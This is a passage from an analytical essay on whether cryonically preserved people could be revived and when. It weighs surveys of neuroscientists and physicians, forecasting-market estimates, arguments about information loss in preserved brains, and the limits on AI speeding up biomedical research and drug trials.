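The worm has only about 300 neurons, yet the median respondent expected emulating it to take another 20 years. The dates for humans are less precise than they look, because the available answers jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. They also refer to the first emulation of any human. That person might be a volunteer whose brain was recorded in life and preserved under perfect conditions, in which case people preserved in the 2010s would be emulated later or not at all. Even so, the forecast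 gives a 10% chance by 2075, which is within the lifetime of many people now alive and sooner than "centuries away" suggests.

Physicians were more doubtful than neuroscientists. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports a survey that the same three researchers ran in October 2025 through an online platform for medical professionals. It asked doctors to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed a brain intact down to the synapses and the placement of key molecules. The doctors gave a median chance of 25.5% that a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality remained, so that technology might one day be able to revive the patient, however far in the future.

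Few real patients would meet that description, so the figure for a typical case should be lower. Kirkey (2026), in *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body*, presented the result to newspaper readers as a one-in-four chance of successful revival, much as the Cryonics Society did. This reading is partly understandable because the question mentions revival. But neither the doctors' 25.5% nor the neuroscientists' 40% includes a date. Both are estimates of the chance that preservation would leave anything a future revival attempt could use, so someone who expects revival in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2400 could both accept either figure.

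Doctors who knew more about preservation tended to give higher estimates, though the correlation was weak. Learning about the subject may have persuaded them, or doctors who already liked the idea may have read more about it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Forecasting sites

Metaculus and Manifold host forecasting questions about revival by a given year. One Metaculus question, open since 2018, is whether anyone cryonically preserved for at least a year will be revived before 2050. In November 2025, the combined estimate from 281 forecasters was 2%. When about that many people had forecast, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 1% to 6%. The mean in May 2025 was 10%, so a minority of forecasters must have given much higher numbers.

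Allowing another half-century made surprisingly little difference. The 6% estimate on ForkLeaf's question about resuscitation before 2100 came from 259 forecasters. By June 2026, there were 302 forecasters and the estimate was 5%. Among other reasons for doubt, users have questioned who would be motivated to take the risk and pay for resuscitation, which is close to Merkle's worry about funding.

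These figures are hard to reconcile with two of the site's longer-range answers, by 77 and 67 forecasters, which together imply a roughly 25% chance of resuscitation or emulation by 2096. That is at least four times the estimate for resuscitation before 2100. Emulation could explain the gap. On Manifold's *If a human preserved through cryonics is successfully brought back to life*, traders gave uploading a 78% chance of being the first route if revival comes before 2100. If uploading accounts for 78% of the 25%, the chance of biological revival is between 5% and 6%, almost exactly the Metaculus estimate. The match is partly luck, as only 15 people had traded on the Manifold question.

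Two other Metaculus forecasts contradict each other. On Metaculus' *What percentage of people cryopreserved between 2020 and 2050 will be revived by 2200?* (2020), 45 forecasters gave a median of 1.42% in July 2025. Their combined forecast gave a 75% chance that more than 0.44%, or about one person in 225, would be revived. But on Metaculus' *Will any person that has been cryopreserved for more than 1 year*, which also counts emulation, 77 forecasters gave only a 50% chance that anyone would be resuscitated or emulated by the same year. The way forecasters enter a percentage may have discouraged answers near zero on the first question, or the smaller group may have been more hopeful. The 50% figure is a midpoint among widely differing forecasts, the middle half of which ranged from 15% to 77% in December 2024.

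Manifold's traders are far more optimistic. In October 2025 they gave revival by 2050 a 15% chance, and they gave 40% on Manifold's copy of the question that Metaculus users put at 6%. In December 2025, the 83 traders on *Will a human preserved through cryonics be successfully brought back to life* put the chance of this happening by the end of 2100 at 49%. That question excludes uploads but doesn't require the revived person to remember anything. Manifold's *Is cryonic reanimation possible with current preservation technology?* (2022) does require memories and personality, and it covers only people preserved before November 2022. In July 2025, its 91 traders gave a 39% chance. Its creator will cancel the bets if the best-preserved brains are destroyed and none of the others can be revived, so the 39% largely excludes the risk that storage fails.

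Manifold's long-range forecasts deserve less trust than those of Metaculus. Traders use play money, and correcting a bad price brings little reward when the payout is 75 years away. One trader observed that you are more likely to be alive when the question is settled if the answer is yes, which gives people a reason to bet on revival whatever they believe. Some of the prices are also inconsistent with each other. In April 2025, the series that includes *Will we get cryopreservation before 2039?* showed a 49% chance of success before 2041 but a 39% chance before 2042, although any success before 2041 would also be a success before 2042.

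The Metaculus figure for 2050 is the most useful of these numbers because it has the most forecasters and the narrowest spread of the November 2025 estimates, and its deadline is close enough for people to picture the steps required. The estimates for 2100 and 2200 mostly show that forecasters have no shared method for thinking about technology that far ahead.

### Whether anyone assumed powerful AI

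People who expect early revival can reply that all these forecasters were imagining ordinary scientific progress. This objection is partly justified for the three surveys, none of which asked respondents to assume powerful AI. McKenzie and colleagues mention AI mainly as a source of uncertainty, since each practitioner had to guess how fast science in general would advance. The practitioners' expertise in preserving brains gives them no special insight into AI.

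Some respondents had clearly thought about how AI might affect revival. One practitioner believed advanced AI made revival less likely. This person expected AI-related crises to arrive faster than progress on revival or uploading, and foresaw an "AI dominance" that would not include reviving anyone.

The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation was 2125, about a century away when they gave it. A tenfold speed-up from AI would shorten that to a decade or so only if the neuroscientists left AI out of their estimates. If they already expected AI to do much of the research, dividing by ten would count its contribution twice. The survey didn't include a question about this, and respondents probably differed.

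A Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), does assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In November 2025, the estimate from 76 forecasters was a 1% chance that uploading would have happened within five years after AGI. A further 89 forecasters gave a 1% chance that it would come before AGI.

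Forecasters on the same site were much more hopeful about living patients. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024), 88 forecasters gave a 65% chance in October 2025. They seem to share Amodei's view that AI will transform medicine within a few years while uploading takes longer. This contrast is better evidence for a long wait than any of the surveys, because a failure to imagine advanced AI cannot explain it. However, the life extension figure is unstable. It was 35% in January 2025, when the question had 49 forecasts.

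Despite its conditional title, Manifold's *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?* resolves yes only if AGI arrives by 2030 and a cure for aging follows by 2040. Its 19% is therefore the chance of both events, not the chance of a cure given AGI. A trader who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 would have to put the chance of a cure after it at 38% to reach 19%.

ForkLeaf's question is a weaker check. Its estimate for 2100 fell from 7% in May 2025 to 5% in June 2026. The change is small and new people joined in the meantime, but the estimate should have risen if forecasters agreed with the optimists that recent progress in AI had brought revival closer.

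Even will_aldred's question leaves the matter open. It excludes biological repair, and it assumes AI that only matches people, which is a weaker assumption than millions of copies that outperform Nobel Prize winners. Its five-year deadline is also short, so someone who expects the first revival 13 years after powerful AI could agree with the 1% forecast.

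## The case that people preserved today cannot be revived

People who expect early revival and people who expect a long wait both assume that preserved brains still hold enough information to restore someone. If the brains don't, people preserved today can never be revived, because even researchers working a thousand times as fast could not recover a memory that has left no trace.

In symbols, let q be the chance that a particular brain still holds the necessary information. The chance of reviving that person by year T is then

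q × P(revival by T | the information survives).

Better AI can raise the second factor towards 1, but the product can never exceed q. Someone who puts q at 5% should put the preserved person's chance of revival by any date at 5% at most, however optimistic they are about AI.

Sceptics have to show that the information is gone, not just hard to read. Cathal O'Connell, who researches the 3D printing of tissue, thinks it is gone. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Why things aren’t looking good for cryogenically frozen people*, he says that everyone frozen so far is "essentially turned to mush" and will never be revived. In the same article, Nick Bostrom says revival should probably work, though it may take superintelligent machines to repair the damage. Both accept that the damage is extensive, but they disagree about whether any information survives that a good enough repairer could use.

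### Damage between cardiac arrest and storage

In New Humanist's *To store perchance to thaw* (2016), Clive Coen, a neuroscientist at King's College London, explains why a whole brain is harder to preserve than the cells and tissues doctors already store and reuse. Those, such as sperm and skin, are loosely packed or only a few layers thick, so antifreeze reaches every cell quickly. In a whole brain, the blood-brain barrier, clogged capillaries and the fatty insulation around nerve fibers slow the antifreeze down. Meanwhile the cells have no oxygen, and neurons in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, are among the first to be damaged. Coen adds that this damage is spread throughout the brain, unlike a stroke, which damages one area and leaves others that may partly compensate.

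Some of the bleakest evidence about delays in preservation comes from people who work in the field. *Brain Freeze*, by Song and Dever, describes experiments from the 1980s in which the cryonics researcher Mike Darwin and a colleague waited before pumping preservatives into cats' brains. After a 30-minute wait, the tissue often looked fine under a light microscope, but an electron microscope showed extensive damage to the synapses. Song later ran hundreds of experiments on rats and mice and found that pumping had to begin within 12 minutes of death, even with a blood thinner given in advance. When it began later, parts of the brain received no preservative.

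The 12-minute limit concerns blocked blood vessels, and the brain's structure lasts longer than that. In their practitioner survey, McKenzie and colleagues asked when it would become impossible to trace 95% of synapses to the cells they came from, assuming cooling began within minutes and future imaging was as good as possible. Most respondents' estimates ranged from 3–6 hours to 2–5 days after cardiac arrest for a 50% chance that this had happened, and from 1–2 days to 5–10 days for a 99% chance. The question was ambiguous because one phrasing implied losing just over 5% of synapses and another implied losing 95%.

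Merkle is more hopeful and thinks delays of up to about 16 hours carry much less risk than delays of many days. He cites a study that recovered 83% of the RNA from part of rats' brains after 16 hours at room temperature, and microscopy in which synapses could still be identified for days. But RNA can survive while the connections around it break down, and recognizing a synapse is easier than working out which cells it joined. Song examined the best-preserved outer tissue of a human brain that was put in fixative after a long delay, and found ruined synapses and tissue full of holes. Song cancelled an Alcor membership because of this finding, though it came from only one brain.

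In *Structural brain preservation* (2024), McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reply that holes like these can squash nearby structures until a microscope no longer shows them, without necessarily destroying the information. They suggest that future researchers could map the remains of broken membranes and synapses, model how they decayed, and work backwards to the original structure. Proteins on each cell's surface might show which fragments belonged together. This develops Merkle's idea that damaged structure can often be inferred from what is left. It would work only while the fragments remain near where they started, so it offers much more to someone preserved after three hours than to someone found after a week. Nobody has yet reconstructed a damaged brain this way, and McKenzie and colleagues call for tests of such methods now.

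A standby team avoids most of the delay after death, but it can't prevent damage beforehand. Song's mentor spent a week in a coma, during which one hemisphere of his brain received no blood. By the time his heart stopped, large parts of his brain were already destroyed.

Ice is a separate danger. *Decompacting Identity* (Darwin, 2026) cites an experiment on a non-biological material in which the pressure between growing ice crystals reached roughly 3,500 atmospheres at −60°C. Darwin compares the likely effect on brain tissue to writing on thin sheets of cold butter and then forcing them through a coarse sieve. Some fragments would stay legible, but much of their original arrangement would be lost. As a former president of Alcor, he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage. He admits that thawing may have caused some of the damage researchers see, because images of rabbit brains prepared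 while still frozen suggest that ice may stretch connections without cutting them. Those images are too coarse to settle whether ice cuts the connections, and they come from brains that had received antifreeze.

This danger affects many of the people in storage. According to figures Darwin quotes, about 23% of Alcor's patients from 2000 to 2020 had no cryoprotectant pumped through them. Another 31% received some but less than the target concentration, and only about 43% reached the level considered necessary for vitrification.

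For the best-treated patients, the dispute is mainly about brain shrinkage. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth wrote in 2015 that cryonics companies had failed for five years to show that their methods preserved the brain's wiring, even under ideal laboratory conditions. In *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle answers that shrinkage makes fine connections hard to trace with existing tools, but that molecular nanotechnology should have no difficulty tracing them. That is plausible if shrinkage squeezes the connections without breaking them.

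Toxicity and cracking are weaker reasons to think the information is gone. A poisoned cell may keep its shape, and a clean crack should leave two surfaces that still match. Coen also objects that aldehydes permanently disable proteins, but a disabled protein can still show where it was.

### Whether memory needs molecular detail

A preserved brain could keep every connection between its neurons and still lose the person, if memories depend on finer details. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, argued this in a 2015 article, *The False Science of Cryonics*. In passages quoted in a forum thread by Ruzeil (2015), *MIT Technology Review - Michael Hendricks opinion on Cryonics*, he says that engrams, the physical traces of memories, consist of chemical modifications, states of gene regulation and the placement of molecules within cells. He accepts that preserving these details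 might be theoretically possible, but says it "certainly is not happening now".

Hendricks gave an example in a comment on Hayworth's response. When the worms learn to avoid a taste, a particular form of insulin receptor moves to certain synapses. As far as he knew, nobody had shown that the wiring or the shape of the synapses also changed. A scan that recorded only shapes might therefore miss the memory.

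Freethought Blogs' *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) adds that preparing brain tissue for an electron microscope destroys information about its proteins and the concentration of its ions. But future researchers might scan stored brains with a different method. The ion concentrations probably don't matter for long-term memory, since memories survive surgery in which the brain's electrical activity stops. The loss of protein information is a more serious concern. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues say that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation is expected to keep proteins and other large molecules in place, but most people in storage did not receive it.

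Some of the missing detail might be recoverable. McKenzie and colleagues point out in a 2024 review that the levels of many molecules in the brain rise and fall together, so researchers could estimate a lost one from those that remain. This would work well for features that follow a general pattern, but less well for whatever makes one synapse different from its neighbors, which is the kind of detail Hendricks has in mind.

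Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some support to both sides. Cooling mature hippocampal neurons makes their dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit, disappear, and warming the neurons brings the spines back in the same places. Temporary damage to visible structure therefore need not erase a memory. But something less visible must record where the spines belong, and preservation would have to keep that too.

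This objection applies even to people preserved under ideal conditions, who are largely unaffected by the argument about delay. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a paper from October 2026, says that whether structure alone would preserve memory "remains unresolved".

### Whether a map without activity is enough

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, thinks a wiring map would leave out too much about how a brain behaves. In a New York Times essay excerpted in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015), he explains that synapses and other parts of neurons constantly adapt, partly to keep the brain stable and prevent seizures. Hormones and chemicals from the brainstem also change how these parts respond. To rebuild a mind, researchers would need to know how each part works and changes, as well as what it connects to.

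Hendricks's worm seems to support this. When he wrote, scientists had known its complete wiring for 30 years but could not simulate its mind. Hayworth replies that they did not yet know enough about how the worm's types of neurons work in general, which they could learn from other experiments. He says that in the retina, where researchers have studied the cell types closely, they can already use some cells' connections to infer what those cells respond to.

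Hendricks and Hayworth also used the word "connectome" differently, as a commenter on Hayworth's response noticed. Hendricks seemed to mean a diagram with neurons as dots and connections as lines. Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from a detailed scan, including the type of each cell and the strength of its synapses. The worm shows that Hendricks's diagram is not enough, but Hayworth's scan might still work. If the missing knowledge is about neurons in general, that is a reason to expect a long wait for revival, which AI might shorten.

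There is also evidence that a model would not have to be perfect. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, without significantly changing the neurons' preference for lines at particular angles. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015) argues that the brain is too noisy to rely on the exact state of individual molecules. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that every detail matters, although a preference for certain angles is much simpler than a childhood memory.

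Miller concedes that, given enough structure, "the rest might be self-correcting". He sees no reason in principle why someone could not one day reconstruct a mind, though he suggests it could take thousands or even millions of years. But he thinks it will be a very long time before anyone can preserve a brain in enough detail. If he is right, the people now in storage are lost even if emulation eventually works.

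Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* objects that critics such as Hendricks confuse cryonics with uploading, when the more conservative plan is to repair the original brain. Nobody would need to model a repaired brain's activity, because its own cells would produce it. This is a good answer to Miller, but a repairer would not know what to put back if the molecules that held a memory are gone.

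### From "impossible" to "unproven"

In his article, Hendricks called revival an "abjectly false hope" and "certainly impossible" with the tissue that cryonics companies store. In a much milder comment to Hayworth, he said he had not dismissed any possible future technology and was objecting to companies selling a service that depended on it. He compared them to someone selling tickets to Mars in 2015.

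Other experts make a more limited claim from the start. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments about cryopreservation and tissue freezing*, Barry Fuller, a professor of low temperature medicine at University College London, says there is "no objective evidence" that a whole human body can survive cryopreservation with working cells. This is easier to defend than the claim that revival is impossible, but it barely constrains q, because cells can stop working without losing the information in their structure.

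Merkle infers too much from the critics' retreat. He asked Hendricks for references and eventually received a link to the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains. He concludes that no published article gives a technical reason why cryonics won't work, and that the simplest explanation is that cryonics does work. A simpler explanation is that few scientists have studied the question and nobody can yet run the decisive test. Elsewhere Merkle puts the chance of success at 85% or higher, but he assumes that the cryopreservation is good and that molecular nanotechnology develops roughly as he expects, which is much of what his critics dispute.

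### Whether a forecast of revival can be refuted

*An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics* (2010) responds to the charge that revival "someday" is "completely unfalsifiable". The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Someone who expects revival "someday" can always wait longer, and can answer any evidence of damage by imagining better repair technology. Merkle suggests counting the survivors among preserved people and a control group after a century, but if no preserved person had been revived by then, a supporter could still ask for another century.

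Cryonics Archive's *Scientists’ Cryonics FAQ* replies that cryonics is a proposal for a technology, so scientists can judge its feasibility from what they already know, just as they showed that spaceflight was possible in theory decades before anyone achieved it. This is a fair defense of asking whether revival is possible, but the comparison is too favorable to cryonics. The physics of spaceflight was well understood, whereas nobody knows exactly what a preserved brain must retain.

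The charge of being unfalsifiable does not apply to forecasts with dates, which can be proved wrong. The sceptics' claim that people preserved today cannot be revived could also be disproved, by reviving one of them.

Researchers can also test parts of the case without waiting for a revival. Hayworth asks whether a detailed scan could show that a particular worm had learned to avoid a smell. Darwin proposes fixing brain tissue while it is still frozen and then using expansion microscopy, which swells a specimen to make fine details visible. This could show whether tissue crushed between ice crystals still has its membranes and synapses. If the tissue has lost them, the case for reviving patients who were frozen without protection would be very weak, whatever AI can do. Good results would still not answer Hendricks's question about molecules. Of the 21 practitioners who answered a question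 about such indirect evidence, 4 said that none of it could convince them a person's information had survived.

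## How much AI can speed up biology and medicine

If a preserved brain still holds the necessary information, the date of revival depends on how fast research can go. People who expect early revival assume that biology is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence, which AI will supply. Others think slow experiments, poor data and cautious institutions limit it at least as much. Amodei accepts these limits but expects AI to find ways around many of them.

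### Speeding up the parts of a project

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much AI could speed up biomedical research. They divided a project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, getting ethical approval, carrying out the experiment, analyzing the data, interpreting the results, writing a paper and getting it published. Carrying out the experiment is physical work, and the other eight tasks are mainly cognitive.

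Hebenstreit and colleagues then searched the literature up to March 2025 and found 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications. Most were either small (below 3x) or very large (above 10x for physical work and above 50x for cognitive work). They used the small speed-ups to estimate that existing AI could make both kinds of work about twice as fast. For much more capable AI in the future, they used the very large ones to set ceilings of 100x for cognitive work and 25x for physical work. AI has improved a great deal since March 2025, so the 2x estimate is now better read as a starting point than as a description of what current AI can do.

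Large reported speedups mostly come from narrow tasks. For example, the AI system PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, while human editors say such an article takes them 10 to 40 hours. For the whole early stage of drug discovery, industry reports estimate a speedup of only 1.3x to 2x. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that published figures may be too optimistic. This is likely, because people rarely publish cases where AI saved no time.

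Eight biomedical researchers assessed whether the ceilings would have been realistic for projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average. Seven thought the ceilings were too high for forming hypotheses and for carrying out experiments, and all seven who answered about designing experiments said the same. The researchers were more open to large savings in ethical approval, writing and publishing. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress, and six called this limit major or crucial.

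Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and they were judging a kind of AI that nobody had yet used. Their doubts about hypotheses could easily prove wrong as AI improves, but some of their reasons would apply however clever the AI was. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to wait three months after an intervention to measure its effect.

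Other delays come from people waiting for one another. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average times of 50 to 138 days for ethical approval. They also cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Institutions could choose to cut these delays without any advance in biology.

### Robots in the laboratory

The 25x ceiling for physical work relies largely on automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments and software helps decide what to try next. One such laboratory ran 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days. A person working by hand would need about half a day for each, so the system was roughly 40 times as fast. Much of the gain came from handling 16 samples at once and working around the clock, but the reactions themselves were no faster than normal.

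Gains like this shrink when the rest of the project is included. One company that runs experiments for remote customers says it delivers publication-quality data 90 times as fast, in 24 hours instead of three months. But by its figures, the time to publication only halved, from about two years to one. In a protein-engineering project that would otherwise have taken 6 to 12 months, automation cut the duration to 6 months. It still took that long partly because the team had to wait for deliveries. The team thought one or two weeks might be possible if the system ran continuously.

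Robots can also miss problems that a person would notice. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, gives an example from Sam Rodriques, head of the AI research organization FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months working out why a project kept failing. The cause was a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. To catch this, a robot would have to notice an oily film in a dish and realize it shouldn't be there. Better AI might well learn to do that, so this is a weaker objection to automation than the time cells take to grow.

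### The limit set by waiting

Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate the length of a project with the formula L = d + N/s from the discussion of Amodei's forecast, but use figures from actual laboratories. If C is the number of years of cognitive work, P the years of physical work and W the years of unavoidable waiting, then at their ceilings the total time is

T = C/100 + P/25 + W.

Take a hypothetical ten-year program with 5 years of thinking, 3 years of laboratory work and 2 years of waiting for animals to develop or patients to respond. With AI at the ceilings it would take

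5/100 + 3/25 + 2 = 0.05 + 0.12 + 2 = 2.17 years.

That is 4.6 times as fast as before. Two years of waiting make up nearly all the remaining time, so even infinitely fast thinking would save only another 18 days. No improvement in thinking or laboratory work could make the program more than five times as fast as it was originally.

The table keeps the 5 years of thinking and 3 years of laboratory work and changes only the waiting.

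| Unavoidable waiting | Total without AI | Total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.5 years | 0.67 years | 12.7x |
| 1 year | 9 years | 1.17 years | 7.7x |
| 2 years | 10 years | 2.17 years | 4.6x |
| 5 years | 13 years | 5.17 years | 2.5x |
| 10 years | 18 years | 10.17 years | 1.8x |

A project can become ten times as fast only if waiting takes up no more than about 8% of its original length. Hebenstreit and colleagues give an example that just meets this condition, in which a three-year project with three months of waiting shrinks to 3.6 months.

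The exact ceilings matter less than one might expect. If the eight researchers are right to be doubtful, and AI speeds up thinking by 10x and laboratory work by 3x, the ten-year program takes 3.5 years instead of 2.17. If AI speeds up both by 2x, it takes 6 years. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain in thinking speed, and raising that to a hundredfold adds little.

Amodei's estimate that major discoveries in biology could come ten times as often may still be right, because more projects can run at once even if each takes as long as before.

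Waiting times are also not completely fixed. Hebenstreit and colleagues assume that scientists will keep doing the same kinds of experiments, and deliberately leave out AI that replaces experiments on cells and animals with simulations, and AI that chooses experiments so well that fewer are necessary. Either could reduce W. Simpler changes, such as using faster-growing bacteria, can also help. McCarty points out that *E. coli*, the bacterium in which most laboratories copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes, while a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides every 9.4 minutes.

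Simulation could save much more time than this, but it would require far better knowledge of cells than biologists have now. According to McCarty, they don't know what hundreds of *E. coli* genes do, and they can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium without trying it. A simulation good enough to replace memory tests on a revived animal would also have to model that animal's brain in great detail, so it would already be close to an emulation.

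### What revival would have to wait for

Biological revival would probably involve a lot of waiting. Suppose a method has to work in mice and then in a larger mammal before anyone tries it on a person. Suppose also that finding a working method takes eight successive rounds of attempts in each species, and that each round needs six months of follow-up because some damage may appear late. Follow-up would then take 2 × 8 × 0.5 = 8 years before the first human attempt, however quickly the AI worked between rounds. Manifold's strict criteria for a human revival would add another six months.

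AI can't shorten a six-month follow-up, but it might reduce the number of rounds needed. A team could test a hundred variations at once and use all the results to plan the next round. If this cut the rounds from eight to three in each species, the total follow-up before the first human attempt would fall to three years. Nobody knows how many rounds revival would need, and a forecast of the lag depends heavily on that number.

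Emulation should involve less of this waiting, because researchers could test models on a single scan as fast as their computers allow. They would still have to build the scanners, train animals, and preserve and scan the animals' brains.

The formula is least reliable for tools that nobody has invented. The speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected came from tasks people already knew how to do, such as analyzing genetic data or making a set of chemicals. They do not show how much AI would speed up the invention of a machine that could repair a brain synapse by synapse. Such a project might have dead ends that take years to discover, and how long it would take without AI is a guess.

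Suppose revival would take 100 years of research without AI, as in Song's guess about what neuroscientists think of uploading. If waiting made up a fifth of that time, and the rest were split between thinking and laboratory work as in the ten-year program, revival would take about 22 years with AI at the ceilings. If waiting made up only a twentieth, it would take about 7 years. Unavoidable waiting is therefore a good reason to doubt that revival will come within a few years of powerful AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could come within a few decades.

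### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drugs are the best test so far of whether AI speeds up medicine as a whole, because a new drug must get through research, laboratory work and trials in people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials test this in hundreds or thousands of people. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which uses figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3. As of the tracker's last check, on November 18, 2026, the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drugs.

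The clearest example of such a drug is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. This is some evidence that AI can form useful hypotheses, though the drug is still unproven.

Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing. Insilico Medicine (2026) says early drug discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years, and Hebenstreit and colleagues give at least 5 to 6 years. Depending on which estimate is used, 18 months could be a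 speed-up of 1.7x to 4x.

The drug then went through a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) report giving 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

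This is encouraging but weak evidence. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the treated group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these puts the difference between the groups between slightly below zero and about 250 ml. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, and liver toxicity was one of the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment.

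In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial, which should last 52 weeks for each of about 320 patients. Respiratory Therapy reports that the main measure is the annual rate of decline in lung capacity, so AI can't do much to shorten the trial. Admilparant, a rival drug from Bristol Myers Squibb, also needed a 52-week trial, ALOFT-IPF, with about 1,255 patients. The 60 mg dose met the trial's main goal, but the 120 mg dose did not reach statistical significance (Johnson, 2026). A result like that is hard to foresee by reasoning alone.

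Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along in development. In its two main phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. The drug also outperformed an existing pill that acts on the same protein, completely clearing the skin of 35% of patients compared with 14%. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

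Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already well known. The head of research at Nimbus said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". BioPharma Dive reported that Nimbus had worked on a drug of this type for a decade by the time zasocitinib succeeded in phase 2.

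Zasocitinib is also relevant to Amodei's argument that highly effective drugs can get through trials quickly. Its effect was large and visible within 16 weeks, yet the FDA's decision will come roughly seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. So a large effect is not enough to get a drug through the present system quickly, though a different system might be faster.

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial. Verge Genomics had used AI to identify the drug's target. According to IntuitionLabs, the company Schrödinger stopped testing another AI-assisted drug in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment. A third, an asthma antibody called GB-0895, is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

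AI-discovered drugs have succeeded more often than other drugs in phase 1 trials and about as often in phase 2. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group, found success rates of 80–90% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2. According to ProMarket, the historical phase 1 rate is about half, and the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules.

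The research firm PitchBook reported similar rates for AI companies, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook found an advantage in phase 2 as well, because it put the industry average at 29%. But those companies had completed only ten trials, so the advantage is at most about one extra success.

Phase 1 mainly shows whether people tolerate the molecule. Phase 2 also tests the idea behind it, since even a perfectly made drug will fail if it acts on something that doesn't drive the disease. The results suggest that AI has so far improved chemistry more than the understanding of disease. PitchBook thinks the phase 1 results may reflect better choices of target, but better targets should mainly improve phase 2 results. The phase 2 record is more relevant to revival, which would depend far more on understanding the brain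 than on designing safe molecules.

This record is also out of date, because a drug that reaches phase 3 in 2026 was developed using AI from several years earlier. If today's AI is much better at understanding disease, trials will not show it until around 2030.

### How much of a trial is unavoidable

Rentosertib's trial dates show that little of the time goes to treating patients. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* gives the dates for the first trial, and AIAIAI.FYI gives the trial registry's estimate of when the second will end.

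| Stage | Dates | Length | Treatment time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2a | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 months | 12 weeks |
| Between the trials | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months | none |
| Phase 3 | September 2026 to October 2029 (estimated) | 37 months | 52 weeks |

The two courses of treatment take 64 weeks in total, just under a fifth of the 78-month period. The rest of the time goes to tasks such as recruiting patients, analyzing results and preparing the next trial. If every patient could start on the same day and the second trial could directly follow the first, the 78 months would shrink to about 15.

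This supports Amodei's belief that trials could be much faster. It also shows why more intelligence might not be enough to speed them up. AI could find suitable patients and write applications, but hospitals, companies and regulators would have to change how they work. Insilico's AI saved between 1 and 4.5 years before the first human trial, and the stages in the table will take 6.5 years.

Revival would avoid some of these delays, since it wouldn't need hundreds of patients. But a failed attempt could destroy the patient's brain, so the people responsible for preserved patients would have good reason to insist on long animal tests first.

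### Missing data

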